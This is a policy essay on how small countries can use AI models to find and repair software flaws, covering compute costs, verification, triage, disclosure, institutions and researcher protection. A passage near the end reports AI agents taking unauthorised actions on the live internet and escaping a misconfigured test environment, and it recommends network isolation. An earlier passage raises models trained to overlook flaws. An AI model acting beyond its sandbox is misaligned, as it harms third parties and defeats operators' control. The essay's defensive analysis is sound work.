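The essay proposes that the European Union host so much American computing that cutting Europe off would also hurt American customers. No small country could do this alone, so for a small country the argument is mainly a reason to keep negotiating for frontier access after it has built a fallback.

### What the computers would cost

Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for K3, which gives a starting point for a budget. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3 of the same size class, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so the same computers should run both. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster work out to $30,000–50,000 and 1.3–1.8 kilowatts per accelerator. The table applies these figures to one country alone and to five countries sharing.

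| | One country, one site | Five countries, one site | Five countries, two sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Total purchase | $1.9–3.2 million | $1.9–3.2 million | $3.8–6.4 million |
| Purchase per country | $1.9–3.2 million | $0.4–0.6 million | $0.8–1.3 million |
| Total power | 83–115 kW | 83–115 kW | 166–230 kW |
| Accelerators per country if all are working | 64 | 13 | 26 |

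A small buyer would probably pay more than these prices, which come from orders of 100,000, and the table leaves out staff costs. Even at double the price, one country's hardware would cost about $4–6 million, well below the tens of millions in Woodward and Rogoyski's table. A smaller model would reduce the cost. Mistral Large 4 would need about 24 accelerators if the number needed rises in proportion to a model's size.

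Sharing one site among five countries cuts each country's bill by 80%, but all five would need it at the same time, because a withdrawal like the one in June affects every foreign customer on the same day. Each country would then have only a fifth of the site's capacity. If the site can examine ten systems a month and each country has four urgent ones, the last country could wait two months. Two sites in different countries would halve that wait and keep some capacity if one site failed, and each country would pay 40% of the price of going alone.

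A country could rent accelerators instead of buying them. Owning them costs $1.05–1.70 per accelerator for each hour of use if the country keeps them for four years, pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and runs them all the time. If they run only a quarter of the time, the cost rises to about $3.60–6.00. These figures exclude staff, so a country could add its staff costs before comparing them with local rental quotes. A rental contract would have to reserve the machines, because other customers would also want them on the day a foreign model became unavailable.

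### What can go wrong

Some governments might download the model files but never buy the computers to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a July letter in which the Little Tech Association, an American group of start-ups, observes that people will ordinarily use the largest open-weight models through specialised cloud providers. If the provider is American, the country has replaced one foreign service with another. Even a domestic computer will contain imported accelerators, but these will keep running if the manufacturer stops selling them, so the country would have years to find replacements.

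The best open-weight models for this work are mostly Chinese, which causes political trouble. In July, the press reported that the United States was considering restricting access to them. The Little Tech Association wrote to the government to defend the models. Two days later, a coalition that included Microsoft, NVIDIA and Mistral argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski note that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

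An American ban would not directly bind a small country that had already downloaded the files. But the United States could make giving up Chinese models a condition of access to American ones. As part of its AI partnership with the United States, the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China. A country that keeps its best fallback could therefore lose access to the best models. In its defence, it could cite the Little Tech Association's letter, which accepts stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary operates or controls, but not for public files that run on domestic computers.

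One reason to worry about a model's origin is how the model might behave. CAISI found that an earlier Kimi model gave heavily censored answers in Chinese. Censorship matters little when a team is reading tax software, but someone could also train a model to overlook certain flaws or suggest unsafe repairs. Keeping the computers off the internet stops the model from sending code abroad, but its reports could still be wrong. The team can plant known flaws in test software and compare what models from different countries find.

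Mistral Large 4 is the obvious second model for that comparison. Mistral says it trained the model from scratch in Europe "with clear lineage". According to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Mistral is selling it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Mistral therefore has a commercial interest in the lineage claim, and a government should ask for evidence of it.

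An untested fallback may fail for mundane reasons. Instructions written for one model often work poorly with another, and the records of past work may be stored in the foreign supplier's account. A drill can reveal these problems and measure how much the team would lose by switching. Suppose the team plants 50 flaws in a copy of an old benefits system. The foreign model finds 40 and raises 60 false alarms, while the fallback finds 30 and raises 150. If each false alarm takes an hour to dismiss, the team using the fallback would miss ten more flaws and spend 90 more hours on false alarms. Using only the fallback for one ordinary week every few months would give the team these figures while it could still return to the foreign model.

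## Turning AI findings into repaired systems

A team gets a list of suspected flaws whether it uses a restricted American model or its own fallback. The list protects nobody until operators are running repaired software. People do most of the work this requires, and some of it has to happen before anyone starts the model.

### Permission and a safe place to test

Suppose a national team of five wants to examine the population register first and then a hospital system sold by a local vendor. The ministry that owns the register may not be able to give permission alone. A contractor may run the register in its own data centre, and part of the code may belong to a company whose licence forbids reverse engineering. The team would then need written consent from the ministry, the contractor and the company. The agreement should name the systems, the testers and the dates, say what the testers may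 do, and include a telephone number that someone answers at night. It should also say whether the team may send the code to a foreign AI provider.

Owners can refuse to have their systems tested. A hospital vendor, for example, may see little to gain from testing that could produce dozens of embarrassing findings. A government can make consent to testing a condition of purchase, but that only helps when a contract comes up for renewal. A law letting the team test the most essential systems without the owner's consent takes longer to pass, but it can also cover existing contracts.

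Private researchers and students also find flaws in public systems, but some don't report them because they fear prosecution. Two recent EU laws gave national response teams a stronger role in coordinating disclosure, but *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) lists the lack of legal protection for people who report flaws as an unsolved issue. A small country could solve it with a short rule that protects anyone who reports a flaw promptly and takes no more data than they need to demonstrate it. The rule would cost almost nothing and might bring in more reports than hiring another employee would.

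Once it has permission, the team builds a copy of the register on machines that are not connected to the live one. The copy should run the same software versions with the same settings, but hold records of invented citizens, so that a leak from the test site exposes no real person's data. The register also exchanges data with the tax office and the police, so the copy needs simple stand-ins for their systems. The team saves a clean version of the copy to restore after each test. To test a water-plant controller, the team may have to buy a second unit.

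No copy of a live system matches it exactly. For example, someone may have changed a setting on the live system years ago without recording it. The team should therefore keep a list of known differences and have the operator check by hand any finding that depends on one of them.

### Running the model and confirming what it finds

In early 2026, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, built a testing system from publicly available models, which it describes in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Several AI agents work through the stages of a professional security test, each looking for a different kind of flaw. Every agent can explore the whole test environment, and the agents share a record of what they have learned so that they can build on each other's discoveries. When the system confirms a flaw, it writes a patch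 and can submit it to the developers for review.

CERT-EU's system consistently found real flaws in production-grade applications. But CERT-EU warns that models can invent flaws, misjudge their severity or propose patches that cause new problems. It therefore wants a person involved in decisions about exploiting and disclosing flaws. It describes checking as labour-intensive even when discovery is fast.

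In August, the software company JFrog examined 55 flaws with CVE numbers, all from one collection on GitHub, a site where developers share code. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI had invented 54 of them, yet they had reached the US government's official database unchecked. So a national team should check some of the flaws it reads about as well as those it finds, at least before it tells a hospital to switch something off.

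A researcher tries to reproduce each finding on the clean copy and checks whether another protection already blocks the flaw. Software can do part of this. Unit 42, the research arm of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, has a system that replays each finding in a clean environment and drafts a patch before a person reviews the result. The DropTimes' *Unit 42 Says AI System Found 14,090 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that the system examined 3,915 projects this way.

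Replaying a finding is a good way to rule out flaws that don't exist, but it cannot show whether a register's rules about who may see which records match the law.

### The ENISA and CERT-EU review

In November, ENISA and CERT-EU reported on an examination of 27 software projects with several frontier models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as a security plug-in for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them, or about three per project (Zorz, 2026, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*).

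The 95% applies only to the issues that maintainers assessed, which may be far fewer than the models first flagged. Suppose the models flagged 300 issues, reviewers discarded 200, and maintainers assessed 88 of the remaining 100. If maintainers confirmed 95% of those 88 as real, that would be only 28% of the issues the models flagged. Zorz gives no figures for staff or hours, so we can't tell how much labour each confirmed issue took.

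The review also covered source code, not live applications, according to a report by The Defiant cited in Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). A flaw in the code may be unreachable in a particular installation, and reading code will not reveal that a water company has left a maintenance account open. A confirmation rate also does not measure how many flaws the models missed.

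The review does show that public bodies can use these models without sending maintainers large numbers of worthless reports. A small country's team could aim for a similar rate of valid reports, but it would need enough people to check them before sending them.

### When findings arrive faster than people can check them

Suppose a model flags 100 findings a week and each takes six hours to check. Checking them all would take 600 hours a week, or 20 people spending 30 hours each. A team of five has 150 hours, enough to check 25 findings, so its backlog grows by 75 a week. After ten weeks, 750 findings are waiting. Even if the team stopped running the model, it would need another 30 weeks to check them.

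| Hours to check a finding | People needed for 100 a week | Findings five people can check | Added to the backlog each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 150 | 0 |

The team of five can keep up once checking a finding takes an hour and a half. If AI cuts that to one hour, about three people are enough, and the delay shifts to whoever has to make the repairs. If half the findings are real and the register's contractor can fix ten a week, the contractor's backlog grows by 40 repairs a week.

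A team that examines its own country's systems can control how many flaws it finds, because it decides how often to run the model. Finding 50 flaws a week when the contractor can fix ten mainly adds to the list of unfixed flaws the team must keep secret. But the flaws are in the register even if the team doesn't look for them, and an attacker may find them first. It is often better to move people from checking to repair. If each check takes an hour, the team of five has 50 hours a week to spare, which it could spend drafting and testing patches for the contractor. In a July note on frontier AI, ENISA (2026) lists a similar shift of resources from discovery to ranking and repair.

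The team should also look for findings with a common cause. If 40 pages of the benefits system fail to check who is making a request, one correction in the code they share may fix all 40.

### Ranking by national consequence

In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 published flaws that researchers had found with AI, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck, the security firm that did the count, found about the same rate for flaws in general. The rate for the flaws in a country's own register is unknown, but a team that fixes flaws in the order it finds them will probably spend most of its time on flaws that nobody would have exploited.

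Standard severity scores narrow the list only a little, since 5,600 of Unit 42's findings, or 40%, counted as high or critical. The scores also describe only the flaw and leave out what the country stands to lose. A flaw that lets any clerk read the whole population register might score lower than one that lets an outsider take over a server holding only canteen menus.

The team already knows from the earlier ranking which systems matter most. To rank the findings, it also needs rough estimates of how likely an attack is before the repair and how long the repair will take. The two flaws below are invented examples.

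| | Flaw in the tax system | Flaw in the permit system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exploitation in the next month | 5% | 30% |
| Harm if exploited | $20 million | $500,000 |
| Expected loss | $1 million | $150,000 |
| Repair time | 40 hours | 2 hours |
| Expected loss avoided per hour of repair | $25,000 | $75,000 |

The tax flaw is more serious, but a programmer fixing both should start with the permit flaw, because this delays the tax repair by only two hours. The probabilities are guesses, so a team would do better with broad bands than with exact figures. Some harms are also hard to express in money, so a flaw that could stop an emergency line should be fixed first regardless of the calculation.

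### Reporting a flaw and getting it repaired

The contractor has a duty to act on findings in the register, but findings in an open-source library go to its maintainers, many of whom already have more reports than they can read. cURL, a tool that countless programs use to transfer data, closed its bug bounty scheme in January after a flood of AI-generated reports. In April, HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the bug bounty scheme it runs for widely used internet software. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) argues that AI-generated reports harm open-source projects much more than they harm Microsoft or Google.

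Good reports can overwhelm a project too. Unit 42's system produced 2,740 findings in 17 projects written in PHP, an average of 161 each. If each finding took a maintainer two hours, 161 would take about two months of full-time work.

Much of the work stops at this stage. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, Infosecurity Magazine reported in November. By that count, 4% of the reported flaws were fixed. Anthropic's own November figure was 12% of nearly the same total, probably because the two counts use different definitions of "fixed". On either figure, at least 88% of the reports had not led to a known repair.

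Figures from Trail of Bits, an American security firm, show more exactly where the delay occurs. By August it had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%. Another 213 had fixes that maintainers had not yet accepted. The remaining 1,357 had only been reported or confirmed, though some were probably false alarms, since the total includes reports that maintainers closed.

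The 213 waiting fixes suggest that sending patches won't be enough to solve the problem. A maintainer still has to read a stranger's patch, and a bad one can break thousands of installations. Somebody who does this work says in a comment on *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero days* that earning maintainers' trust and getting patches accepted is also very challenging.

Maintainers may fix a larger share of flaws when they receive fewer reports at once. FuzzingBrain, a system that tests open-source software automatically, found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers patched 36 of the flaws, or 58%. It found just over two flaws per project, compared with 29 for Trail of Bits. The two efforts also differed in the age of their reports and the kinds of flaw they looked for, so the number of reports may explain only part of the difference in patch rates. A small team can more easily keep its batches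 small, because it cares about only a few libraries. It can ask each maintainer how many reports they can handle, and send the most serious first, with a test that reproduces the flaw and a patch it has already tried. It could also pay maintainers for their time.

### Checking that the repair is installed

*EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. These companies often manage the computers of many smaller organisations, so one slow provider can leave dozens of town halls exposed.

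CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, seven days before the patch comes out. An operator that takes 90 days to install the patch is then exposed for 97 days. CERT-EU wants critical flaws in exposed systems fixed within days, but it also notes that responsible patching needs testing and a way to undo the change. In its July note, ENISA expects more frequent patches to cause more disruption to services. The operator can help prevent this by trying the patch on the team's test copy before installing it on the live register.

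Operators may say they have patched a system when an administrator has updated only eleven of twelve servers, or has installed the patch without the restart that activates it. The team should therefore collect version numbers automatically where the law allows, and follow up on any machines that return none. It should also repeat its original test on the updated copy, since a patch can close one route to a flaw and leave another open.

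Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, recently carried a case through all these steps. With help from OpenAI's models, it found six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system on network equipment made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Its researchers directed the search and checked the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska then confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen. Poland has far more specialists than a small country, but a small team could also take on a project of this size.

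### Foreign products that the country cannot repair

CERT Polska had a vendor that acted. When a vendor is slow, the country can press it, isolate the product or disconnect it.

Pressure on a vendor works better when it comes with proof of the flaw. CERT-EU's *Taking 'execute logging' a bit too literally* describes an investigation that began with a rumour of an unpatched flaw in Citrix NetScaler, American equipment that many organisations place between their networks and the internet. A team that can test such a rumour can protect the country's systems before the vendor admits the problem. It can also send the vendor evidence that is hard to dismiss.

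Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting (OpenSSF, *Guide to the EU CRA Sept 11 Deadline for Manufacturers*, 2026). Its remaining requirements apply from December 2027. The reporting duty does not cover a flaw that only the national team knows about, so contracts still matter. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Raises the Bar on Vulnerability Awareness and Secure-by-Design Software*, ENISA's Hans de Vries argues that AI scanning has removed companies' excuse for not knowing about their own flaws. A government could require suppliers by contract to search their products with a capable model and repair serious flaws by a fixed deadline. A small country may not be able to insist on this alone, but several that buy the same hospital system might.

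While it waits, the operator can isolate the product by taking it off the internet, accepting connections only from known computers, or putting a filter in front of it that blocks suspicious requests. CERT-EU says shared filtering services can roll out new rules within hours, while patches often take weeks. OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense* advises operators to verify these measures as well as apply them. The team can check a filter by repeating its test on the copy with the filter switched on.

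Sometimes the only safe response to a flaw is to take the system offline. On 21 October, operators in many countries temporarily closed websites because of serious flaws. Hundreds of Icelandic sites were vulnerable, and those that went offline included the sites of the University of Iceland, Reykjavík City and the bus company Strætó. Prompt patching would not have been enough, because attackers had tried to use the flaws several days before the updates came out (Bernharðsdóttir, 2026, *Árásir hófust áður en gallarnir voru lagfærðir*).

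Five weeks later, Reykjavík disconnected systems again, this time because it was under attack. Reykjavík City (2026) said it acted as soon as it detected the attack on 25 November. Specialists from the security firm Syndis and the national response team, CERT-IS, joined the city's staff, and the city expected several days of disruption. Teige reported that investigators were still assessing on 27 November what the attackers had reached.

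The city did not mention AI in its statement. Iceland's civil protection authorities and CERT-IS cited AI as their reason for activating a national response plan at the same time, but they were referring to its growing use in attacks on Iceland and neighbouring countries, according to DV's *Viðbragðsáætlun almannavarna virkjuð vegna tíðra netárása með gervigreind* (2026). By contrast, the European Commission confirmed that an attack on its own systems was AI-assisted, took services offline to contain it, and had no evidence of a data breach, according to Arghire's *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (2026).

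Comparing the cost of a shutdown with the expected cost of an intrusion helps officials decide whether to disconnect a service. If closing a service costs $200,000 a day and an intrusion would cost $20 million, closing it is worthwhile when the chance of an intrusion that day exceeds 1%. The threshold is higher for a hospital system, because the shutdown itself can harm patients. Officials are unlikely to do this calculation well during an overnight emergency, so a government should settle in advance who may disconnect each essential service, and staff should practise running the service on paper.

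### Risks that the team itself creates

After a few months, the team will have a list of ways into the country's most important systems. An intruder who stole it would save months of work. The team should keep the list on computers with no internet connection, let each researcher see only the systems they work on, and delete each working exploit once the flaw is repaired. The team should also monitor its own tools, because security teams run many scanning programs, often with wide access to the systems they examine. CERT-EU reports that a compromised version of Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws, gave attackers access to the European Commission's public website platform.

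Strangers can also obtain code that the team sends to an AI service abroad. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that researchers at the industrial security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November, with unique web addresses and login details planted in them. Outsiders visited the addresses and used some of the login details. Dragos found evidence of break-ins at providers, and of unauthorised access by companies that sell computing through marketplaces for AI services. The newsletter does not say how often this happened or at which services, so it is a poor guide to the risk with any one developer. A national team can cheaply test its own provider by sending it dummy code with planted passwords and checking whether anyone uses them. The team should buy access directly from the developer,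 and remove every real password and key from its code before submitting it.

With orphaned software, there is nobody to send the report to. The company that wrote the software for a land register may have closed, or the only maintainer of a software library may have stopped working on it. ENISA's note raises concerns about products that are no longer supported, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned about equipment in essential infrastructure that cannot receive normal security updates. If the state has the source code, its team can write the patch itself. Otherwise it has to isolate the system and plan a replacement, which may take years. Publishing the flaw would mostly inform attackers, so the team should warn the other users it can identify before publishing. Governments can avoid some of these cases by requiring vendors to deposit their source code with a third party,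 who hands it over if the vendor goes out of business.

AI agents may leave the test site. In July, a model that Britain's AISI was testing with internet access took harmful actions against a real software project. CERT-EU also mentions 19 instances in which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions on the live internet. It mentions another case in which Kimi K3, one of the models a country might use as its fallback, got out through a misconfigured test environment. If a national team's agent did this to a company abroad, the register owner's permission would not cover it, and the team might have committed a crime.

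Instructions to stay inside the test site are therefore too weak a safeguard. The network should block every outside connection. A team that uses a foreign model online needs one exception, for the developer's service, and should route that traffic through a separate machine that the agent cannot control. The test copy should contain no password that works anywhere else, and someone who can stop the run at once should be on duty throughout.

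## Choosing an institution: national team, outside institute, volunteers or shared body

A government can have its cyber agency examine the population register, pay a university or test institute to do it, organise volunteers, share a team with other countries, or leave the work to an ally or a contractor. This choice affects who directs the people doing the work, who sees their findings and how soon anyone who resigns is replaced.

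### Four ways to source a vital function

Raieste and colleagues want the government to decide in advance who would be responsible, in the worst crisis, for each function that the country cannot lose for more than minutes. The state can run the function itself, regulate a domestic supplier, pool the supply with allies under a treaty, or buy it from a company under a contract that lets the state inspect the company's work (audit rights) and take its data and continue elsewhere (exit rights).

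This list was written for services such as identity and payments, but it also works for the research that protects those services. A unit in the national agency is the in-house option, and a test institute can act as the domestic supplier. Volunteers aren't on the list, though they have a large role elsewhere in the doctrine. Raieste and colleagues most want to avoid an arrangement that nobody chose. Many small countries probably have such an arrangement for finding flaws, because they have always relied on foreign vendors.

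The doctrine also treats the custom systems around a frontier model as more important than the model. For a research team, these systems are the test copies, the records of past findings and the tools that connect the model to both. An exit clause should cover all of them, because a contractor who keeps the only working test copy of the register is very hard to replace.

### A unit inside the national agency

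Switzerland is larger than most small countries, but it publishes figures for its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Swiss NCSC became a federal office under the defence minister in 2024. Swissinfo reported that the centre's annual budget would rise from 13.7 million to 14.5 million francs, which would pay for four more full-time posts. It also reported that experts doubted this would be enough to keep up with attacks. Parliament raised the budget again in late 2025, according to the Swiss NCSC.

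Unlike outsiders, an agency unit can see secret intelligence about which systems attackers are probing. A ministry will also share a register's code more readily with another part of government, and the unit is close to the officials who can order an operator to install a fix.

A national team's main weakness is that responding to incidents crowds out research. Switzerland's NCSC received around 63,000 voluntary reports in 2024, or about 170 a day, according to the *2024 Annual Report* of the Cyber-Defence Campus, a research unit in the Swiss defence ministry. The Campus also reports that the NCSC counted 164 incidents at critical infrastructure between April and September 2025, or about six a week. Software can sort most of the phishing reports, but staff have to speak directly to affected infrastructure operators, such as power companies.

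The Swiss NCSC seems to leave much of the hands-on testing to others. According to its progress report on the national strategy, *Bericht zur Umsetzung der Nationalen Cyberstrategie 2025*, the agency supported coordinated disclosures that year while a separate institute carried out technical tests. The federal administration also ran a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report. A smaller agency that wants its own researchers could set a written limit on the number of days a year they spend on incidents.

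An agency can also lack independence. If its researchers find that the minister's flagship benefits system exposes everyone's income, they may face pressure to call the problem minor. Some outside researchers may hesitate to report flaws to an office in a defence ministry, in case the military exploits them instead of getting them fixed.

### Keeping specialists

A public agency usually pays less than a bank, so it has to attract people with interesting work, legal access to systems that are off limits to everyone else, and job security. Raieste and colleagues make senior management responsible for retention. Besides pay, they recommend security clearances that take no longer than hiring in industry, job rotations, and sabbaticals. They also want governments to publish how many people leave each year, by role, so that the public can see when a team is shrinking.

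Small teams need this more than large ones. Suppose each member of a team of five has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. On average the team loses one person a year, but it has a 26% chance of losing two or more, at least 40% of its staff. If recruitment and clearance take nine months, such a loss can stop the work almost completely. Assuming independence understates the risk, because people who leave often recruit their former colleagues.

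Rotations can help with this. A specialist who returns from a year at the electricity company knows how it has connected its controllers. Some won't return, but the country keeps their skills, and the team has someone at the company it can call.

### An independent test institute

Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC), which found the hospital flaws described earlier, is an association in the canton of Zug. The canton agreed to pay up to 7.55 million francs towards setting it up, in stages until 2024 (Kanton Zug, *Kantonsratsbeschluss betreffend Beitrag des Kantons Zug zur Unterstützung des Aufbaus*, 2022). That is about 2.5 million francs a year over three years, or roughly a sixth of the national agency's budget. The institute could also earn fees, so the grant is not a measure of its full costs.

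An institute can spend months on one product, as the hospital tests show, because incidents don't interrupt its work the way they interrupt an agency's. The testers worked in several hospitals under real conditions, and three of the flaws they found were in the most critical category, according to the NTC. The NTC sent details of the flaws directly to the hospitals and manufacturers.

An institute can let researchers publish their work, teach and move between projects, which an agency often can't. In July 2025 Zug's government proposed to finance a long-term research partnership between the NTC and ETH, the federal technical university (Kanton Zug's *Kantonsratsbeschluss betreffend Finanzierung einer langfristigen Forschungszusammenarbeit* (2025)). A partnership like this could also supply the institute with graduates who already know its work.

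An institute has no power over the owners of the systems it tests. If a vendor refuses access or ignores a finding, the institute can only persuade, publish or ask a regulator to act. A small country that sets one up should therefore give the national agency a duty to follow up the institute's serious findings.

Relying on client fees can also lead an institute to neglect the systems that most need testing. The NTC's core task is to test connected products for companies, public bodies and other clients, and Kanton Zug expected it to support itself after the start-up grant. By late 2025 the institute was talking to business associations and companies about becoming members, but none had committed, and it planned to recruit more cantons in 2026, according to Kanton Zug. But paying clients choose what gets tested, and a vendor whose old hospital system is full of flaws has little reason to order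 a test. A government that wants systems tested when no client will pay for it has to keep funding the work itself.

Switzerland also had to keep the institute separate from the agency. Florian Schütz, a founding member of the NTC's board, gave up his seat for governance reasons before becoming director of the national agency. In a small country the same few experts often sit on several boards, so such conflicts of interest are likely to be common.

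The two bodies can still work together. After they jointly tested open-source software, the Swiss NCSC began looking at how to make such testing permanent. So far the work has been a pilot, and its testers may find other jobs while officials decide what to do next.

### Volunteers, reserves and Estonia's mobilisation policy

Raieste and colleagues propose planning cyber defence the way the Nordic countries plan total defence, with one national workforce instead of separate budgets that compete for staff. Their plan starts with teaching citizens to recognise phishing and fake official messages. Universities then train specialists and teach security to engineers, lawyers and administrators. A permanent professional staff does the daily work, and reservists join it in a crisis. The plan also includes shared services for small organisations and pooling with allies.

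The reserve gives a state extra people it could not afford to employ all year. Raieste and colleagues think its value depends less on its size than on how often reservists practise with the response team, the regulator and the operators of essential services. They also want governments to pay teachers to spend time inside the agencies they teach about, because courses otherwise fall behind attackers' methods.

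Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit is the best-known reserve of this kind. It belongs to the Defence League, a voluntary military organisation, and grew out of the 2007 cyberattacks on the country. Many of its members work in security for companies or the government, so the state can draw on private-sector skills without paying private-sector salaries. Members join for the training, the companionship and a sense of duty.

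Such a reserve is less dependable in a nationwide attack because some of its members would also be needed by their employers. If 60 people are on the list and 40 of them also protect banks, telecom companies or ministries, only 20 might be free to help. A government can ask employers beforehand whom they would release. Reservists are also better suited to a crisis or a two-week examination than to pressing a vendor for six months about a repair.

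The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) organises volunteers to scan the internet for systems with known flaws and warn the owners. Some also look for new flaws. In April 2021 DIVD reported seven flaws to Kaseya, which makes software that IT service companies use to manage their clients' computers. Kaseya was still working on fixes on 2 July, when the ransomware group REvil used one of the flaws in an attack that reached up to 1,500 businesses. DIVD scanned for exposed Kaseya servers and passed on lists of them. Within two days the number it could reach fell from over 2,200 to under 140. Kaseya had also told its customers to switch the servers off, so DIVD cannot take credit for the whole fall.

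A paid team would have struggled to do this faster. But volunteers choose what interests them, and work on a widely used American product earns more recognition than work on a municipal permit system. Volunteers can also burn out or get a job that forbids outside work. A country that depends on them should pay at least a small staff to handle reports, keep the servers running and answer legal questions.

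### Legal protection for people who report flaws

An owner can give outsiders permission to test its systems. Swiss Post, for example, invites hackers to attack its electronic voting system. Its *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test* (2024) records four findings, one of which Swiss Post confirmed as a minor flaw. The finder received 4,500 francs, including a bonus. But DIVD's volunteers cannot rely on such permission, because they scan thousands of systems whose owners have never heard of DIVD.

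Belgium has protected such researchers by law since February 2023 and revised the rules in 2024. Researchers who look for a flaw without the owner's permission do not commit a hacking offence if they meet certain conditions. They must not intend to defraud or do harm, and must do only what is necessary and proportionate to show that the flaw exists. They must send a short notice to both the owner and the national cyber agency within 24 hours of finding a possible flaw, and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish the flaw without the agency's consent. They need a written agreement before looking for flaws at some sensitive bodies, such as the intelligence services and the courts.

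The Netherlands relies mostly on a policy of its public prosecutors, who consider whether a researcher acted in the public interest, went no further than necessary and could have demonstrated the flaw less intrusively. DIVD has worked under this policy for years, so a statute isn't strictly necessary. But volunteers may want stronger legal protection than a prosecutors' policy, and a new organisation in another country would not have DIVD's reputation.

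An office that receives reports of security flaws makes reporting easier, but a researcher who fears prosecution for finding a flaw also needs a law that explicitly permits the test. A speaker in Austria's upper house said in December 2025 that a new cybersecurity law would create such an office (Austrian Parliament, 2025).

AI makes two of the Belgian conditions harder to meet. A model might flag 50 possible flaws in an afternoon, and the researcher would have to notify the owners within 24 hours, before having time to check most of them. An agent can also do far more than is needed to prove a flaw, such as copying a whole database when one harmless record would be enough. A country that writes a similar law now could start the 24-hour deadline when a person confirms the flaw, and make researchers responsible for everything their agents do.

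The protection also ends at the border. A Belgian volunteer who tests a server in another country may break that country's law, and cloud services often make it hard to know where a server is. Neighbouring countries that want to share volunteers therefore need similar laws, or at least an agreement between their prosecutors.

### A body shared by several countries

Raieste and colleagues recommend pooling expertise both within and between countries. Every ministry in a country can use the same response team and specialists instead of hiring its own. The researchers call pooling between countries the only credible way to obtain the rarest skills, such as testing new AI systems for misuse.

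Pooling makes a team more stable as well as cheaper. If five countries each contribute five people, the joint team has 25. If each person has the same 20% chance of leaving in a year, the joint team has about a 2% chance of losing at least 40% of its staff, compared with 26% for a team of five. It can also employ someone who works only on water-plant controllers, which one country would find hard to justify.

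Sharing a team can make decisions much slower. Suppose a team shared by five countries needs every member's consent to warn the public about a flaw, and each government answers within a day 80% of the time. All five will answer within a day only about a third of the time. The members could avoid this delay by letting the team's director decide about shared software and each country decide alone about its own systems.

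Secrecy is a harder problem for a shared team. When the team finds a flaw in one country's tax system, specialists from four other countries may learn how to break into it. Some of those countries' intelligence services would want that information, even if the governments are friendly. The team can restrict each finding to the people who need it, but if only a country's own citizens may work on its systems, the team of 25 largely becomes five small teams again. Member countries could start with software they all use, as Estonia, Finland and Iceland could with X-Road.

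The members also have to agree whose systems come first. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, created by the Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025, consists of private companies that ENISA hires in advance to help with serious incidents. When several requests arrive together, its written rules give weight to the severity of the incident, the kind of organisation affected and the risk of spread to other countries. The Reserve's budget is €36 million over three years, or about €440,000 per member state each year if they all used it equally.

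These criteria are reasonable, but they could put a small country at a disadvantage, because an outage in Malta is less likely to spread than one in Germany. The rules also allow up to 48 hours for an answer, while the attacker in Saxton's example took full control of a network in three hours, so the reserve is more useful for recovery than for stopping an intrusion. If the companies aren't needed for an emergency, member states can use them for preparatory work, including security tests. A small country should ask for this work early, since it may be the only part of the reserve that finds flaws before attackers do.

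### Help from an ally or a contractor

Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 320,000 people, lost most of its government's online services to a cyberattack in November 2022. Officials went back to paper and private email accounts, and some services stayed down for weeks. Australia sent specialists to help rebuild the network.

The help was valuable, and Vanuatu could hardly have employed enough people to do the same work, but the help came after the damage. An ally usually has no reason to spend months studying a smaller country's payroll system before anything goes wrong, and may not know which services people need back first. Vanuatu already had a national response team and belonged to the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network, through which governments in the region share warnings and advice, but neither replaces someone who examines the country's own systems.

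An ally can help more if its people already know the country. Estonia trains regularly with the Maryland National Guard, its partner under a US military programme. In May, more than 40 Guard members spent a week with their Estonian counterparts at a training centre in Tallinn (Ames, 2026, *Maryland Guard and Estonian partners defend critical infrastructure in dynamic cyber exercise*). If Estonia later asked them for help, they would at least know whom to contact.

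But an ally can withdraw, lose interest or run out of money. In April 2025 the US contract that pays for the CVE programme, the international numbering system for flaws, came within a day of expiring before the government extended it. The June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's models did not exempt allies at first. A small country can't prevent such decisions, but it can keep its own copies of the records and test results that an ally helped to produce.

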